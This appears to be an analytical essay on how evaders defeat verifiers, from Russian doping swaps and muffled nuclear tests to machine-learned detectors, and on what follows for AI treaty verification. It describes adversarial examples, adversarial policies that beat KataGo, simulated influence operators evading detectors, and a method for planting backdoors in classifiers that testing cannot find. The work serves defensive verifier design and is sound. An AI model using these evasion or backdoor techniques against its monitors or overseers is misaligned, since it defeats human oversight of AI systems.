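The requirement for individual proof also favours athletes whose samples were swapped skilfully. If Rodchenkov's account is right, a careful swap with the athlete's own urine would leave normal salt levels and matching DNA, so the only evidence would be the marks on the cap. Those marks would show that somebody had opened the bottle, but not that the athlete knew. Some of the 28 may have escaped punishment because the FSB and the laboratory hid the swaps well, and others may have done nothing wrong.

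The IOC regretted that the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) panels had not taken the proven manipulation into account, RTÉ's *CAS clears 28 banned Russian athletes* reports. The court's announcement had already stated that the panels' task was to assess 39 individual cases, not to determine whether an organised scheme existed. The Sports Integrity Initiative's *Legkov & Zubkov* (2018) concludes that anti-doping rules are designed to punish athletes and cope badly with corrupt institutions.

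Arms control treaties bind states, so proof of an organised scheme could establish a breach even if nobody could trace every part of it. The court's caution matters more in a dispute about a single event, such as the tremor near Lop Nur in June 2020. Evidence that a state has cheated elsewhere makes a new accusation more plausible but cannot show what happened on that day. Many American analysts overlooked that distinction before the Iraq war.

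## Machine-learned detectors against opponents who adapt

The Moscow laboratory could rehearse for drug tests because it owned the same kind of equipment as the laboratories it was trying to fool. Rehearsal is easier when the verifier is software. A machine-learned detector is a program whose rule for telling violations from permitted activity is learned from labelled examples. During training, an algorithm adjusts the program's weights, often millions of numbers, until its outputs match the labels. Anyone who obtains a copy of the detector can test violations on it thousands of times a day, and the failed attempts leave no evidence for an inspector to find.

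### How an accurate detector can be easy to fool

A detector learns any pattern that separates its training examples, even one that has little to do with the violation. Suppose every explosion in a set of seismic recordings took place in the daytime near one quarry. The hour and location would then separate explosions from earthquakes as well as the shape of the waves does, and a detector that relied on them would also score well on new recordings from that quarry. An evader could defeat it by setting off an explosion at night somewhere else. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination*, warn that seismic detectors may rely on location and timing in this way.

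An opponent can also exploit many weak patterns at once. The simplest detector multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose every weight has size w, but some are positive and some negative. Random noise that moves each input up or down by a small amount ε mostly cancels out, and typically changes the score by about εw√n. An opponent who knows the sign of each weight can move every input by ε in the direction that lowers the score, which reduces it by εwn. That is √n times the typical change from noise, or 100 times for an image of 10,000 pixels.

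Natural noise would almost never line up like this, so a detector can pass a test on any number of natural images and still fail on the deliberate change. Researchers use the term "adversarial example" for an input altered to mislead a detector. In an image, the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. Modern detectors are far more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015) that these detectors behave enough like one for similar arithmetic to apply.

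### A superhuman Go program and its weak opponent

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), the attacker won more than 97% of its games by tricking KataGo into serious blunders. Yet human amateurs easily beat the attacker.

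KataGo beats the best humans, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, so no single scale of strength can describe these results. A rating from ordinary games predicts KataGo's results against opponents who are trying to play well. The attacker looked for positions that ordinary opponents had little reason to create and that KataGo misjudged.

Wang's team could run KataGo's network on any position they chose, but did not need direct access to its weights. Their method was simple enough that human experts who learned it could consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. An evader may therefore need a lot of computing to find a blind spot but very little to use it.

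In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences for KataGo: training it on hand-built examples of the positions it had misjudged, training it over repeated rounds against new attackers, and changing the design of its network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but freshly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one, so the defended programs had learned to handle particular examples of the weakness but still had it.

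Go should suit a defender, since its rules never change and a program can play as many practice games as its owners can afford. It also suits attackers, who can practise against a copy of the program and lose without consequence, though they need a good deal of computing to train an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MADRID, a method that needs less computing because it searches directly for situations a given program handles badly, without training an opponent first. A tester could run such a search on a verifier before putting it into service, and an evader with a copy of the verifier could do the same.

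### Why replaying old attacks can mislead

A common way to test a defence is to replay past attacks and count how many it would have stopped. This can favour the wrong defence if attackers change their behaviour in response.

Suppose a company's software has two weaknesses, A and B, and its staff can repair only one each month before the next update brings both back. Of 100 past attacks, 80 used A and 20 used B. Against these attacks, always repairing A would have let 20 succeed, while choosing A or B at random each month would have let through 50 on average. But if attackers know that the company always repairs A, they will use B, and all 100 attacks will succeed. Random repairs would still let through only 50 on average. If only a share q of attackers adapt, always repairing A lets through 20 + 80q attacks, which is worse than repairing at random once q passes 37.5%.

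*CyGATE* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2025) models the choice of repairs as a game in which a simulated attacker keeps estimating which weaknesses the defender has repaired and chooses its targets accordingly. The study compared four fixed repair rules with one that changes its priorities as it observes the attack. The adaptive rule prevented all compromises in 21% of its 100 simulated runs, against 11% for the best fixed rule, which prioritises the most valuable machines.

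The adaptive rule also spent nearly twice as much on repairs as that fixed rule, so its flexibility may not explain the whole difference. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether the five rules would have ranked differently in a replay of old attacks.

### Testing detectors with fresh opponents

A tester can train a new attacker against each detector instead of replaying old attacks. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, did this for detectors of state-backed influence campaigns, in which operators run networks of accounts that pose as ordinary users. They used data from 20 campaigns that Twitter had exposed between October 2018 and February 2021, training on 12 and holding back eight. The data include only campaigns that Twitter caught, so they have the same gap as any accuracy record that leaves out undiscovered violations.

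The detector processes an account's history one post at a time, and after each post it flags the account, passes it as genuine or waits for another. The simulated operator chooses the emotion of its next post, whether to write something or retweet, and how long to wait. A fixed language model then writes the text. The operator can observe whether the detector is still waiting and its final decision, but not its internals.

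Tian and Rizoiu compared four detectors. They trained one only on the archived campaigns and another alongside a single type of operator that kept adapting to it. They trained the other two against operators from ten simulated games, with one detector facing the games in random order and the other from easiest to hardest. They then froze all four and trained new attackers against each for 100 rounds, using three starting behaviours and repeating each five times.

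The table shows each detector's F1 score on unseen accounts from the campaigns it was trained on, and its miss rate against the most successful of the three kinds of new attacker. The F1 score combines misses and false alarms into one number, where 1 is perfect.

| How the detector was trained | F1 score on archived campaigns | Worst miss rate against fresh attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Archived campaigns only | 0.90 | 81% |
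| Against one type of adapting operator | 0.85 | 64% |
| Against ten games' operators, random order | 0.89 | 37% |
| Against ten games' operators, easiest first | 0.91 | 23% |

The first and last detectors' scores in the first column differ by 0.01, which is within the variation between repetitions, but the first detector missed 81% of the accounts run by its most successful attacker and the last missed 23%. A buyer who saw only that column would have no reason to prefer the last detector to the first. The buyer would also have rejected the detector with the lowest score, although it withstood attack better than the one trained only on the archive. All four detectors had false-alarm rates of 10% to 13%, so the better results did not come from flagging more accounts.

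The detector trained against one type of operator worked better against attackers that resembled that operator. It missed 31% of accounts when a new attacker started from the same behaviour as the operator it trained against, and 64% when the attacker started by imitating the archived campaigns. Testing only against the first kind of attacker would have underestimated the detector's worst miss rate by about half.

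The 23% is the most that these attackers achieved, not an upper limit, and a longer attack might have done better. The fresh attackers also began from the same three behaviours as the operators that the best detector had trained against, so its training had partly prepared it for them. They could change only the emotion, type and timing of posts, whereas real operators can also change whom they follow, what images they use and how their accounts cooperate.

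The archive-trained detector's reported F1 score of only 0.28 against operators that had first practised on another detector is hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. The paper also reports a miss rate of 46% against such operators and a general false-alarm rate of 12%, which together would give a score of about 0.70. The comparison between detectors does not depend on the 0.28 score, since the miss rates come from a separate experiment.

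Real accounts can also evade a detector without being designed to. Tian and Rizoiu tested the archive-trained detector on accounts linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, with the threshold set to flag 10% of genuine users. It missed 58% of the GRU accounts, and the best detector missed 27%. These accounts mostly published original posts through Twitter's own website or app, and only 14% of their tweets were retweets.

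Tian and Rizoiu had also developed a measure of how differently two groups of accounts behave, so that testers would know which new groups to try first. Detectors generally transferred less well between groups that were further apart on this measure. But of the groups they compared, the GRU's accounts were the closest to those of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose accounts supplied much of the training data. Based on the measure, the GRU's accounts should have been among the easiest for the detector to catch, but the detector missed them more often than any other group's.

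### What an attacker gains from access

An attacker who has a detector's weights can calculate which changes to an input will lower the detector's score most. One who can only submit inputs and see the verdicts has to learn by trial and error. An attacker with neither kind of access can train a separate detector for the same task and learn to evade that one. The same changes may also work against the real detector, because detectors trained on similar examples tend to learn similar patterns.

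Tian and Rizoiu's experiment lets us compare the last two kinds of attacker. Some operators had learned to evade other detectors but had never faced the one trained only on the archive. That detector missed 28% to 46% of them, depending on their starting behaviour. It missed 52% to 81% of fresh attackers after they had received 100 rounds of feedback from it, so seeing its verdicts nearly doubled the miss rate.

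The detector would have missed some accounts even if their operators had not tried to evade it, so the first range overstates the effect of practice on other detectors. A related measure, the estimated share of accounts that last to the end without a flag, corrects for this. Practice on other detectors raised that share by 17 to 32 percentage points over operators that only imitated the archived campaigns. An attacker can therefore gain a good deal without practice on the real verifier.

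Attackers who could see the real verdicts gained little from practising on a substitute first. The detector's final miss rate against them was 81%, compared with 78% against those who began by imitating the archive, and it passed 50% after about 14 rounds instead of 18. The training penalised the imitators for straying too far from real operators' behaviour, which may explain even this small difference.

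None of these attackers had the detector's weights. The simulated spammer that defeated Dalvi and colleagues' filter did, but spam and influence campaigns differ too much for a comparison to show how much having the weights helps an attacker. It is fair to conclude that keeping the weights secret does not protect a detector if an attacker can see enough of its verdicts.

### Seismic classifiers without muffled tests

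A treaty body that wanted a learned detector for muffled nuclear tests would have almost nothing to train it on besides the Sterling and Azgir tests. Kong and colleagues mention a 1990 classifier that separated earthquakes from past nuclear explosions in Nevada with 97% accuracy, so a program can learn from nuclear tests where a country has carried out many. For small explosions, researchers have to train on chemical ones instead.

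Kong and colleagues used recordings of nearby earthquakes and of 90 underground chemical explosions set off for research at four places in the United States. Many stations recorded each explosion, and the researchers cut each recording at 21 slightly different starting points to give the program more training examples, which produced 178,059 explosion records.

The large number of records can make the evidence seem greater than it is. If a classifier recognised every record and an analyst treated them as independent, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.002% on its miss rate. But the records came from only 90 explosions, for which the limit is about 3.3%. Even that limit would apply only to explosions like those 90, none of which was nuclear.

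Kong and colleagues' classifier scored 0.99 on recordings from the same regions as its training data. The score is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen explosion record as more explosion-like than a randomly chosen earthquake record. A simpler method, which used only the ratio of P-wave to S-wave strength, scored 0.872.

The researchers then trained the classifier on three regions and tested it on the fourth. Its performance dropped markedly, while the simple ratio's dropped only a little. A combination of the two did best in every region. The ratio probably carries over well because it reflects how explosions and earthquakes move rock, which is similar everywhere, whereas the classifier had also learned details specific to its training regions. Nobody in these regions was trying to deceive the classifier, so the drop shows only how much a change of location can reduce performance.

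Some of the labels were also wrong. For one of the four regions, the US Geological Survey had listed 76 events during the research period, and six of them were the researchers' own explosions, labelled as earthquakes. The researchers had not tried to hide these explosions. If a similar error went unnoticed in training data, the program would learn to treat some explosions as natural.

This classifier would also have been of little use in the dispute over the alleged Chinese test of June 2020. All its recordings came from stations within 250 kilometres of the source, and the Makanchi station, which recorded the 2020 event, is nearly three times as far from Lop Nur. Research suggests that the ratio of P-waves to S-waves works for small events if analysts average it over many stations, but in 2020 they had data from only one station.

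Developers could train a classifier on computer simulations of muffled tests instead, but the simulations may be wrong. Training data from the codes that overestimated the muffling at Azgir would have shown a much weaker signal than real stations recorded. The chemical explosions that American researchers are now muffling in Nevada should provide better examples, at least for that kind of rock and that method of muffling.

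### How much harder it is for a state

Most of these attackers worked entirely inside a computer. A state has to change real objects, can seldom ask a treaty verifier for a verdict, and may face several kinds of sensor at once. Each difficulty gives the verifier some protection, but how much depends on what the state is hiding.

Changing real objects to fool a verifier is expensive when the violation is a nuclear explosion, because the state has to dig a cavity, but it can be cheap when the verifier relies on photographs. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du et al., 2022) showed that specially designed printed patterns on or near cars made a program that detects cars in aerial images much less effective. Hiding a missile launcher from several satellites in changing light and weather would be harder, but the experiment shows that such attacks can work without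 control over individual pixels.

An evader must also preserve whatever made the violation worthwhile. When Tian and Rizoiu rewarded simulated operators only for attracting reactions, some took up the rapid, emotional retweeting typical of the archived campaigns. The archive-trained detector became better at catching the operators, with its score rising from 0.73 to 0.92. Operators rewarded for both attention and evasion usually had to compromise. Two of the three types lost 12 percentage points of the survival they had gained by evading, but the type that had practised on a separate detector lost only three. A state with experience of evasion may give up less than its opponents expect.

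For nuclear tests, the limit on queries is the strongest part of the reply. Tian and Rizoiu's attackers needed 14 or more rounds, each with a batch of simulated accounts, to escape the weakest detector half the time. A state can't practise like that with forbidden explosions, but it can lawfully set off chemical ones near its own seismometers and run a substitute classifier on the recordings. It could also photograph camouflaged vehicles from its own aircraft and test the images on as many detectors as it likes. It would not have practised against the verifier's own detector, but the influence-campaign experiment suggests that some of the practice would carry over.

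Using several sensors helps most when no single trick can fool them all. Suppose each of three detectors misses half of all designed violations. If their misses are independent, all three will miss a violation only 12.5% of the time. If they were trained on the same photographs and share a blind spot, they could all miss it close to 50% of the time. A seismometer and a satellite make a better pair than two image detectors, because netting that hides a shaft from cameras does not weaken the seismic waves from an explosion inside it.

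## Who gains when a verifier's workings are known

Every evader in these cases knew something about its verifier, but that knowledge ranged from a guess about old inspection habits to a working copy of the program.

| Case | What the evader knew | How it learned this | What exposed it, or failed to | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffled nuclear tests | How a cavity weakens seismic waves, and roughly what stations detect | Published research and its own explosions | Foreign stations detected the Azgir test of 1976 | Monitors above 1 or 2 kilotons; unclear below |
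| China, June 2020 (unproven) | The same, if there was a test | Published research | One station recorded a weak signal of uncertain cause | Unknown |
| Iraq, 1980s to 1995 | That the IAEA checked only declared sites; later, much of what UNSCOM knew | A former inspector, and spying on UNSCOM | A human source, suppliers' records and a defector | Iraq for years, then the inspectors |
| North Korea, 1992 to 1994 | Probably the IAEA's older habits, but not its laboratory methods | Past inspections | Swipe samples and satellite photographs | The IAEA in 1992; North Korea in 1994 |
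| India, 1995 to 1998 | When satellites passed, and some of what they showed | Predictable orbits, an American protest and a newspaper | Nothing in time; India announced its tests | India |
| Russian doping, 2011 to 2015 | How long drugs stayed detectable, and how to open the bottles | Its officials ran the laboratory, and the FSB studied the bottles | An insider, retests and marks inside the caps | Russia at the Games; investigators later, in part |
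| Machine-learned detectors | The detector's verdicts, or the program itself | Researchers gave the attackers access | Varied training caught more attackers | Mostly the attackers |

Knowledge of the verifier was only one cause of these outcomes. India succeeded partly because the United States had assigned a single analyst to its test site. The table leaves out any state that studied a verifier, cheated and went undetected, so it probably understates how often such knowledge helps.

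### Schedules, thresholds, methods and weights

A state that knows only the schedule can choose when and where to break the rule with almost no effort. Iraq planned to take its reactor fuel just after an inspection, and India timed its work for gaps between satellite passes. Inspectors can make such knowledge worthless by changing their dates. Satellite operators find it harder to change their schedule, because moving a satellite to a new orbit uses fuel.

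An evader that knows the detection threshold knows how weak a signal must be to escape notice. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the Open Skies Treaty, which allows observation flights over other countries only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. A state that knows the resolution also knows what is too small to appear in the images. This knowledge helps most when the evader can shrink or divide its violation. A factory can spread its waste over many days, but a state cannot replace a large nuclear explosion with a series of small ones.

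Bagunu (2026), in *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping–Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution*, simulated an opponent who exploits a threshold. Two users exchange quantum signals to create a secret key, and anyone who intercepts the signals disturbs some of them. The users abandon the key when errors reach about 11%. Intercepting every signal would cause about 25% errors, so on a noiseless link an eavesdropper could intercept up to 44% of them and stay below the limit. The simulated eavesdropper used the error rate the users announced to learn when to attack and when to hold back. Real users also shorten the key to remove what an eavesdropper might have learned, so the simulation does not show that the encryption fails.

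An evader who knows the method knows which traces to suppress, and North Korea made its mistake in 1992 because it lacked this knowledge. But some methods work even against an evader who understands them completely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check where an exported AI chip is. Trusted servers at known places send the chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is less than 150 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

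The smuggler's best chance is to steal the private key that identifies the chip and have another machine answer from the declared location. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say it is unclear whether current chips would protect their keys against someone who can take the chips apart.

Model weights reveal more than any of these, because they include blind spots that the verifier's builders have not found. An evader with a copy can test as many planned violations as it likes and commit only one that passes. The influence-campaign experiment showed that keeping the weights secret gives limited protection, and the Go experiments showed that retraining may leave much the same weakness in place.

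### A public rule with a secret draw

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. One was that a cipher system should not need to be secret, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Only the key, the setting its users choose, has to stay secret. This principle is advice to designers and does not require anyone to publish a system.

Shannon (1949), in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, gave the advice a mathematical form. He treated a cipher as a set of possible transformations of a message, with a probability for each key. He assumed that the enemy knows the whole set and all the probabilities, but not which key the users drew. Shannon called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", and compared it to the assumption in game theory that an opponent finds out a player's strategy. A system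 with only one key has no secrecy, because anyone who knows the system can read the message.

A state that knows a fixed inspection timetable can plan violations around it. Suppose inspectors can visit three of ten sites in each period. If the state breaks the rule at a site the timetable never includes, the inspectors will never detect the violation. If they instead draw three sites at random each period, 36 of the 120 possible draws include the site of the violation. The chance of detection is then 30% in each period and 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, over five periods. These figures hold even if the state knows the selection method, the probabilities and every earlier draw.

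They do depend on several other conditions, as the next table shows.

| Situation | Chance of detection in one period | Over five periods |
|---|---|---|
| Secret random draw, perfect inspection | 30% | 83% |
| The state learns of half the visits in time to clean up | 15% | 56% |
| Inspectors on the site miss 90% of designed violations | 3% | 14% |
| The violation is at an eleventh, undeclared site | 0% | 0% |
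| Known timetable that omits the guilty site | 0% | 0% |

Leaks like those in the second row have happened. Russian officials learned of WADA's surprise visit from visa applications, and Iraq bugged the inspectors' hotel rooms. The third row describes blind spots, which random visits do not fix. The fourth describes Iraq before 1991, and the same situation could arise with AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists secret national data centres among the main threats to an agreement. The inspectors' main difficulty would be discovering that such a project exists.

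Each draw must also be independent of earlier ones. Suppose inspectors instead visited the ten sites in random order and repeated none until all had been visited, which would take four periods. They would certainly catch a violation that stayed in one place. But a state that can move its equipment, as Iraq did on trucks, would need to escape detection only in the first period. It could then move the equipment to a site the inspectors had just visited and keep it there safely until the round ended. Its total risk over the four periods would be 30%, compared with 76% if every draw were independent.

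Random inspection works better when a violation needs many sites. If inspectors visit three of ten sites at random, they have a 71% chance of visiting at least one site involved in a violation that occupies three. The chance is only 30% if the state needs one site for one period. Melman expected inspectors to have the first sort of advantage over a state producing missiles.

By Kerckhoffs's rule, several of the historical verifiers were badly designed, because they depended on the evader not exploiting a fixed orbit, a list of declared sites or a flaw in a bottle cap. A random draw is easier to protect because inspectors can replace it with a new one. They can't do the same with a seismic station's sensitivity, which depends on its instruments and the local rock.

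### When openness helps both sides equally

Software engineers have argued for decades about whether publishing a program's code helps attackers or defenders more. Anderson (2002), in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, showed that under certain assumptions publishing the code makes no difference. He started from the standard result that testers of large programs find the most obvious faults first, and that after t hours of testing and repair the remaining failure rate is roughly K/t, where K depends on the original quality of the code.

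Now suppose that secrecy makes every fault λ times harder to find. If the testers work under this handicap, t hours of testing find only as many faults as t/λ hours would with open code, so the program keeps a higher failure rate of λK/t. The attacker has the same handicap, so the two effects cancel and the attacker finds faults at a rate of K/t, as with open code. If λ is ten, 10,000 hours of testing find only as many faults as 1,000 hours would without secrecy, but an attacker still needs about 10,000 hours to find a fault.

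Anderson (2005), in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, recalled that some people had taken this as a general claim that open systems are no better than closed ones. The original paper has a long section on why one kind may be better than the other, and the historical cases give several more reasons.

The model assumes that both sides are equally hindered, but in Moscow and at Pokhran they were not. Rodchenkov could examine everything in his laboratory, while WADA mostly sent it test samples from outside. If this made WADA's task ten times harder, the model implies that Rodchenkov would find weaknesses ten times as fast as he would if both had equal access. The imbalance was even greater with the American photographs of 1995, because India learned something from them and the Americans learned nothing new.

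Access to cavity decoupling was closer to equal, because both superpowers knew the idea and experimented with it. Monitors have probably gained more from this openness, since they can practise on earthquakes and chemical explosions, while an evader cannot rehearse safely.

Defenders also have to repair the faults they learn about. Anderson describes security companies that kept quiet about faults until television publicity forced them to act. One company spent a nine-month notice period arguing over which department was to blame. WADA responded somewhat similarly to Pishchalnikova's 2012 warning.

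An attacker benefits most clearly when a system has many rare faults. Anderson imagines a program with a million faults, each of which would appear on average once in a billion hours. An attacker needs only one fault and can expect to find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 faults, so there is only about one chance in 1,000 that the repairs include the fault the attacker found. A large neural network may well resemble this program, judging by the trouble researchers had in defending KataGo. The seismic network has a few well-known weaknesses that many experts have studied, so publishing its workings should be much less dangerous.

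### How much the attacker learns

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the American law professor Peter Swire argued that the effect of a disclosure on security depends on how much it teaches attackers and how much it helps defenders improve. He was trying to reconcile the programmers' maxim that there is no security through obscurity with the wartime poster slogan "loose lips sink ships", and he argued that each is right in some circumstances.

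| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Little help to attackers | Public domain | Open source |
| Much help to attackers | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Secrecy works best against a first attack and worst against opponents who can probe repeatedly. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an earlier draft by Swire (2001), contrasts a pit covered with leaves with a hidden camera. An intruder who sees a companion fall into the pit will step around it next time, but intruders can pass the camera again and again without learning where it is, unless the defender publishes the pictures. The defender can make the pits effective again by filling in old ones and digging new ones at random, which is similar to choosing inspections by secret draw.

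The United States showed India its satellite photographs in 1995, which was close to publishing them. Swire's account also explains why secrecy protects a software detector poorly.

The theory's weakness is that a government must decide what to disclose before it knows how much its opponent will learn. A 2004 post on the Shostack + Friends Blog objected that this is harder to estimate than Swire allowed, and noted that his model ranks it only as high or low. The disagreement over how much India learned from the photographs supports this objection.

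Swire concluded that disclosure tends to help attackers in a military setting, where a commander can identify friendly defenders and order them to make improvements. Disclosure helps defence more when there are many outside users and no way to inform only the friendly ones. A treaty verifier meets both of these latter conditions. Each state relies on it to watch the others, so each would benefit from learning about its faults. But each state is also a possible evader, so nobody can tell the defenders about those faults without also telling the attackers.

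### An AI verifier that rival states share

If two rival countries agree to ban certain uses of AI and have a program check their data centres for violations, each will want to know that the other has not rigged the program.

Testing a program from outside cannot establish that it has no hidden backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to add a backdoor to any classifier, so that whoever holds a secret key can control its answer. The backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the key's owner can produce but that a program can check. The altered classifier checks for a valid signature in tiny details of the input, such as the last digits of its numbers. If it finds one, it gives the answer the key's owner wants. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the original. Under standard cryptographic assumptions,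 a tester without the key has no practical way to find even one input on which the two classifiers differ.

A simpler backdoor shows why more tests would not help. If a particular pattern of 64 bits triggers it, about one random input in 18 billion billion will do so. A tester who tried a billion random inputs a second would need nearly 600 years on average to trigger it. Until then, the rigged verifier would have the same accuracy record as one without the backdoor.

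The rivals will therefore ask to see the weights and the training data. An expert who can read the program may notice a part that checks signatures. But Goldwasser and colleagues also planted backdoors in two simple kinds of network by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can find these backdoors, even with the complete network and its training data. Goldwasser and colleagues left open which other training methods can be tampered with in this way, so the proof does not show that someone could hide a backdoor this well in a large modern network.

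Other inspection methods also have limits. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with weapons that trained experts can measure against objective standards. Researchers who try to explain what a network's components do cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

One remedy is for the rivals to generate the random numbers jointly and check that training followed the agreed steps. If at least one rival's contribution is truly random and neither can change its contribution after seeing the other's, this should defeat a backdoor that depends on tampering with the random numbers. The remedy works when the parties have agreed on the data and the method and only need someone to run the computation. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the problem much harder when one party also supplies the expertise.

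Even if joint training succeeds, each state ends up with a complete copy of the verifier and can practise evading it. This access helps the states rule out rigging, but it is a more reliable aid to designing violations.

Instead of a shared program, Scher and Thiergart propose a classifier that one country builds and its rival must run on the inputs and outputs of its own AI systems. The rival could check that the classifier sends back little more than "permitted" or "not permitted", but could not see its internals or judgements. If each country does this to the other, the backdoor problem becomes smaller. The builder has no reason to excuse its rival's violations, so the rival mainly has to fear false accusations and leaks. An international committee could examine the flagged material, but it would then see some of the rival's secrets.

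Scher and Thiergart also think such a classifier could tolerate a high miss rate, because a serious violation would need many queries and one detection would be enough. If it had an independent 99% chance of missing each forbidden query, it would still have a more than 99.99% chance of catching at least one of 1,000. But an evader who found a blind spot could send all 1,000 queries through it, and the misses would no longer be independent. The argument is therefore sound for careless violations but much weaker for designed ones. Its strength depends on how well the builder can hide the classifier's verdicts as well as its weights, and a government may infer the verdicts from whether anyone complains.

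A trusted third party could hold the weights for both countries. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says it would be extremely difficult to find one that all major powers would accept, and proposes tamper-resistant devices on AI chips instead. The rivals would still have to trust whoever designed the devices. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that the mere belief that chip monitoring might fail could undermine an agreement. As a last resort, states could switch off their chips and let rival inspectors confirm it, but they would lose all the income from running AI on them.

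### Checks that depend less on secrecy

States can avoid some of this dilemma by relying on physical limits. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to let a data centre run AI models while making it too slow to train large ones. During training, thousands of chips must exchange long lists of corrections to the model's parameters. Running a finished model mostly requires sending text in and out. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within groups of, for example, 128 chips, but only very slow ones between groups.

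For a model with 405 billion parameters, exchanging one 16-bit correction per parameter takes about 16 seconds at 400 gigabits per second and 75 days at one megabit per second. An evader that knows this gains little, because it still has to move the data, but it learns where to direct its efforts. Compressing each correction to one bit would cut the 75 days to under five, and adding a hidden radio link as fast as a 5G phone would cut that to less than a quarter of an hour. Scher and Thiergart therefore add cameras, random inspections and enclosures that block radio signals.

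Random choices can protect other checks, and cryptography can address Iraq's complaint that inspectors might choose sites in order to spy. Suppose the 120 possible draws in the earlier example are numbered 0 to 119. The inspectors secretly pick a number and publish a hash of it, a short code that does not reveal the number but would expose any later change. The inspected state then announces a number of its own. The inspectors add the two, subtract 120 if the total is 120 or more, and visit the three sites in the draw with that number. Afterwards they reveal their number, and the state checks it against the hash.

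The inspectors cannot control this draw because they committed to their number before hearing the state's, and the state cannot predict it. The inspectors have to hash their number together with a long random string, because otherwise the state could compute the hashes of all 120 possible numbers and find the match. But inspectors who choose sites this way cannot follow a tip. UNSCOM found Iraq's enrichment machines by acting on information from people and satellites, so a sensible treaty would reserve some visits for sites the inspectors suspect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates surprise inspections of data centres as feasible now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

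Randomness offers less protection to the AI program itself. An operator could secretly choose among several classifiers each week, but an evader might find a violation that deceives them all. Goldwasser and colleagues also examined adding random noise to inputs to disrupt a backdoor's hidden signal. This works only if the defender can limit the signal's size. A builder who knows what noise to expect can design a backdoor that survives it.

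Independent sensors reduce the need to trust any one program. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than 20 verification mechanisms and groups them into six layers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic between a data centre's computers and the outside world, so that the two sides need no processor they both trust. But six programs that analyse the same recording will all miss traffic sent through a second cable that bypasses the recorder. An electricity meter or a heat sensor would provide a better check, because neither relies on the recording. Each new instrument also gives the inspected state another reason to fear espionage, as Saddam Hussein did.

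A verifier can sometimes delay disclosure until it no longer helps the evader. An inspection draw is no use to an evader once the visits are over, and a laboratory that stores samples can even put off choosing the test. Delay works less well for methods because they stay in use for years, as American satellite photography did after 1995. Publishing retired model weights may also be risky, since simulated attackers who had practised on other detectors had an advantage against a new one. During any delay, the other states also have to trust the verifier. Without a fixed publication date, an embarrassed operator may keep postponing disclosure.

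### Trials with an opposing team

A verifier's owners can have a team design violations and count how many the verifier catches, which gives them cases that an ordinary accuracy record lacks. If the verifier catches all 20 violations in such a trial, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 14%, but only for violations that such a team would design. If all 20 are variations of one idea, the trial has tested little more than that idea.

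Having several teams helps. Anderson notes that a program can seem very reliable after one person has tested it for a long time, then quickly show several faults when a second person tries it. The teams should also start with different information. One could receive only the inspection schedule, another the thresholds as well, and another the full weights. Comparing their success would provide an estimate of how much each disclosure helps an attacker, which Swire's model requires.

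Existing AI proposals contain only pieces of such a trial. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines, from the evader's side, whether a state could train advanced models in undersea data centres and whether heat, noise or images would reveal them. An opposing team should ask this sort of question, but the paper covers only one evasion route and involves no attempt to hide a real installation from real monitors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes trying verification methods on export controls before relying on them in a treaty. That would test the methods against real smugglers, who have strong motives but usually fewer resources than a state.

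A favourable result can also go out of date quickly. Bagunu trained an eavesdropper and a detector against each other in turn for 20 rounds, testing each new detector against a newly trained eavesdropper. The results did not settle, so a detector's success in one round did not guarantee success in the next. At the lowest noise level, the eavesdropper kept its opportunity. At a moderate level, the detector held it back on average, though the advantage kept shifting between them. These swings were about as large as the chance differences between repeated training runs, so they are better evidence for the need to repeat trials than for a regular cycle of attack and defence.

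*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a four-level scheme for AI audits. The top level includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests of hardware and continuous monitoring for active deception. The scheme's designers call its highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

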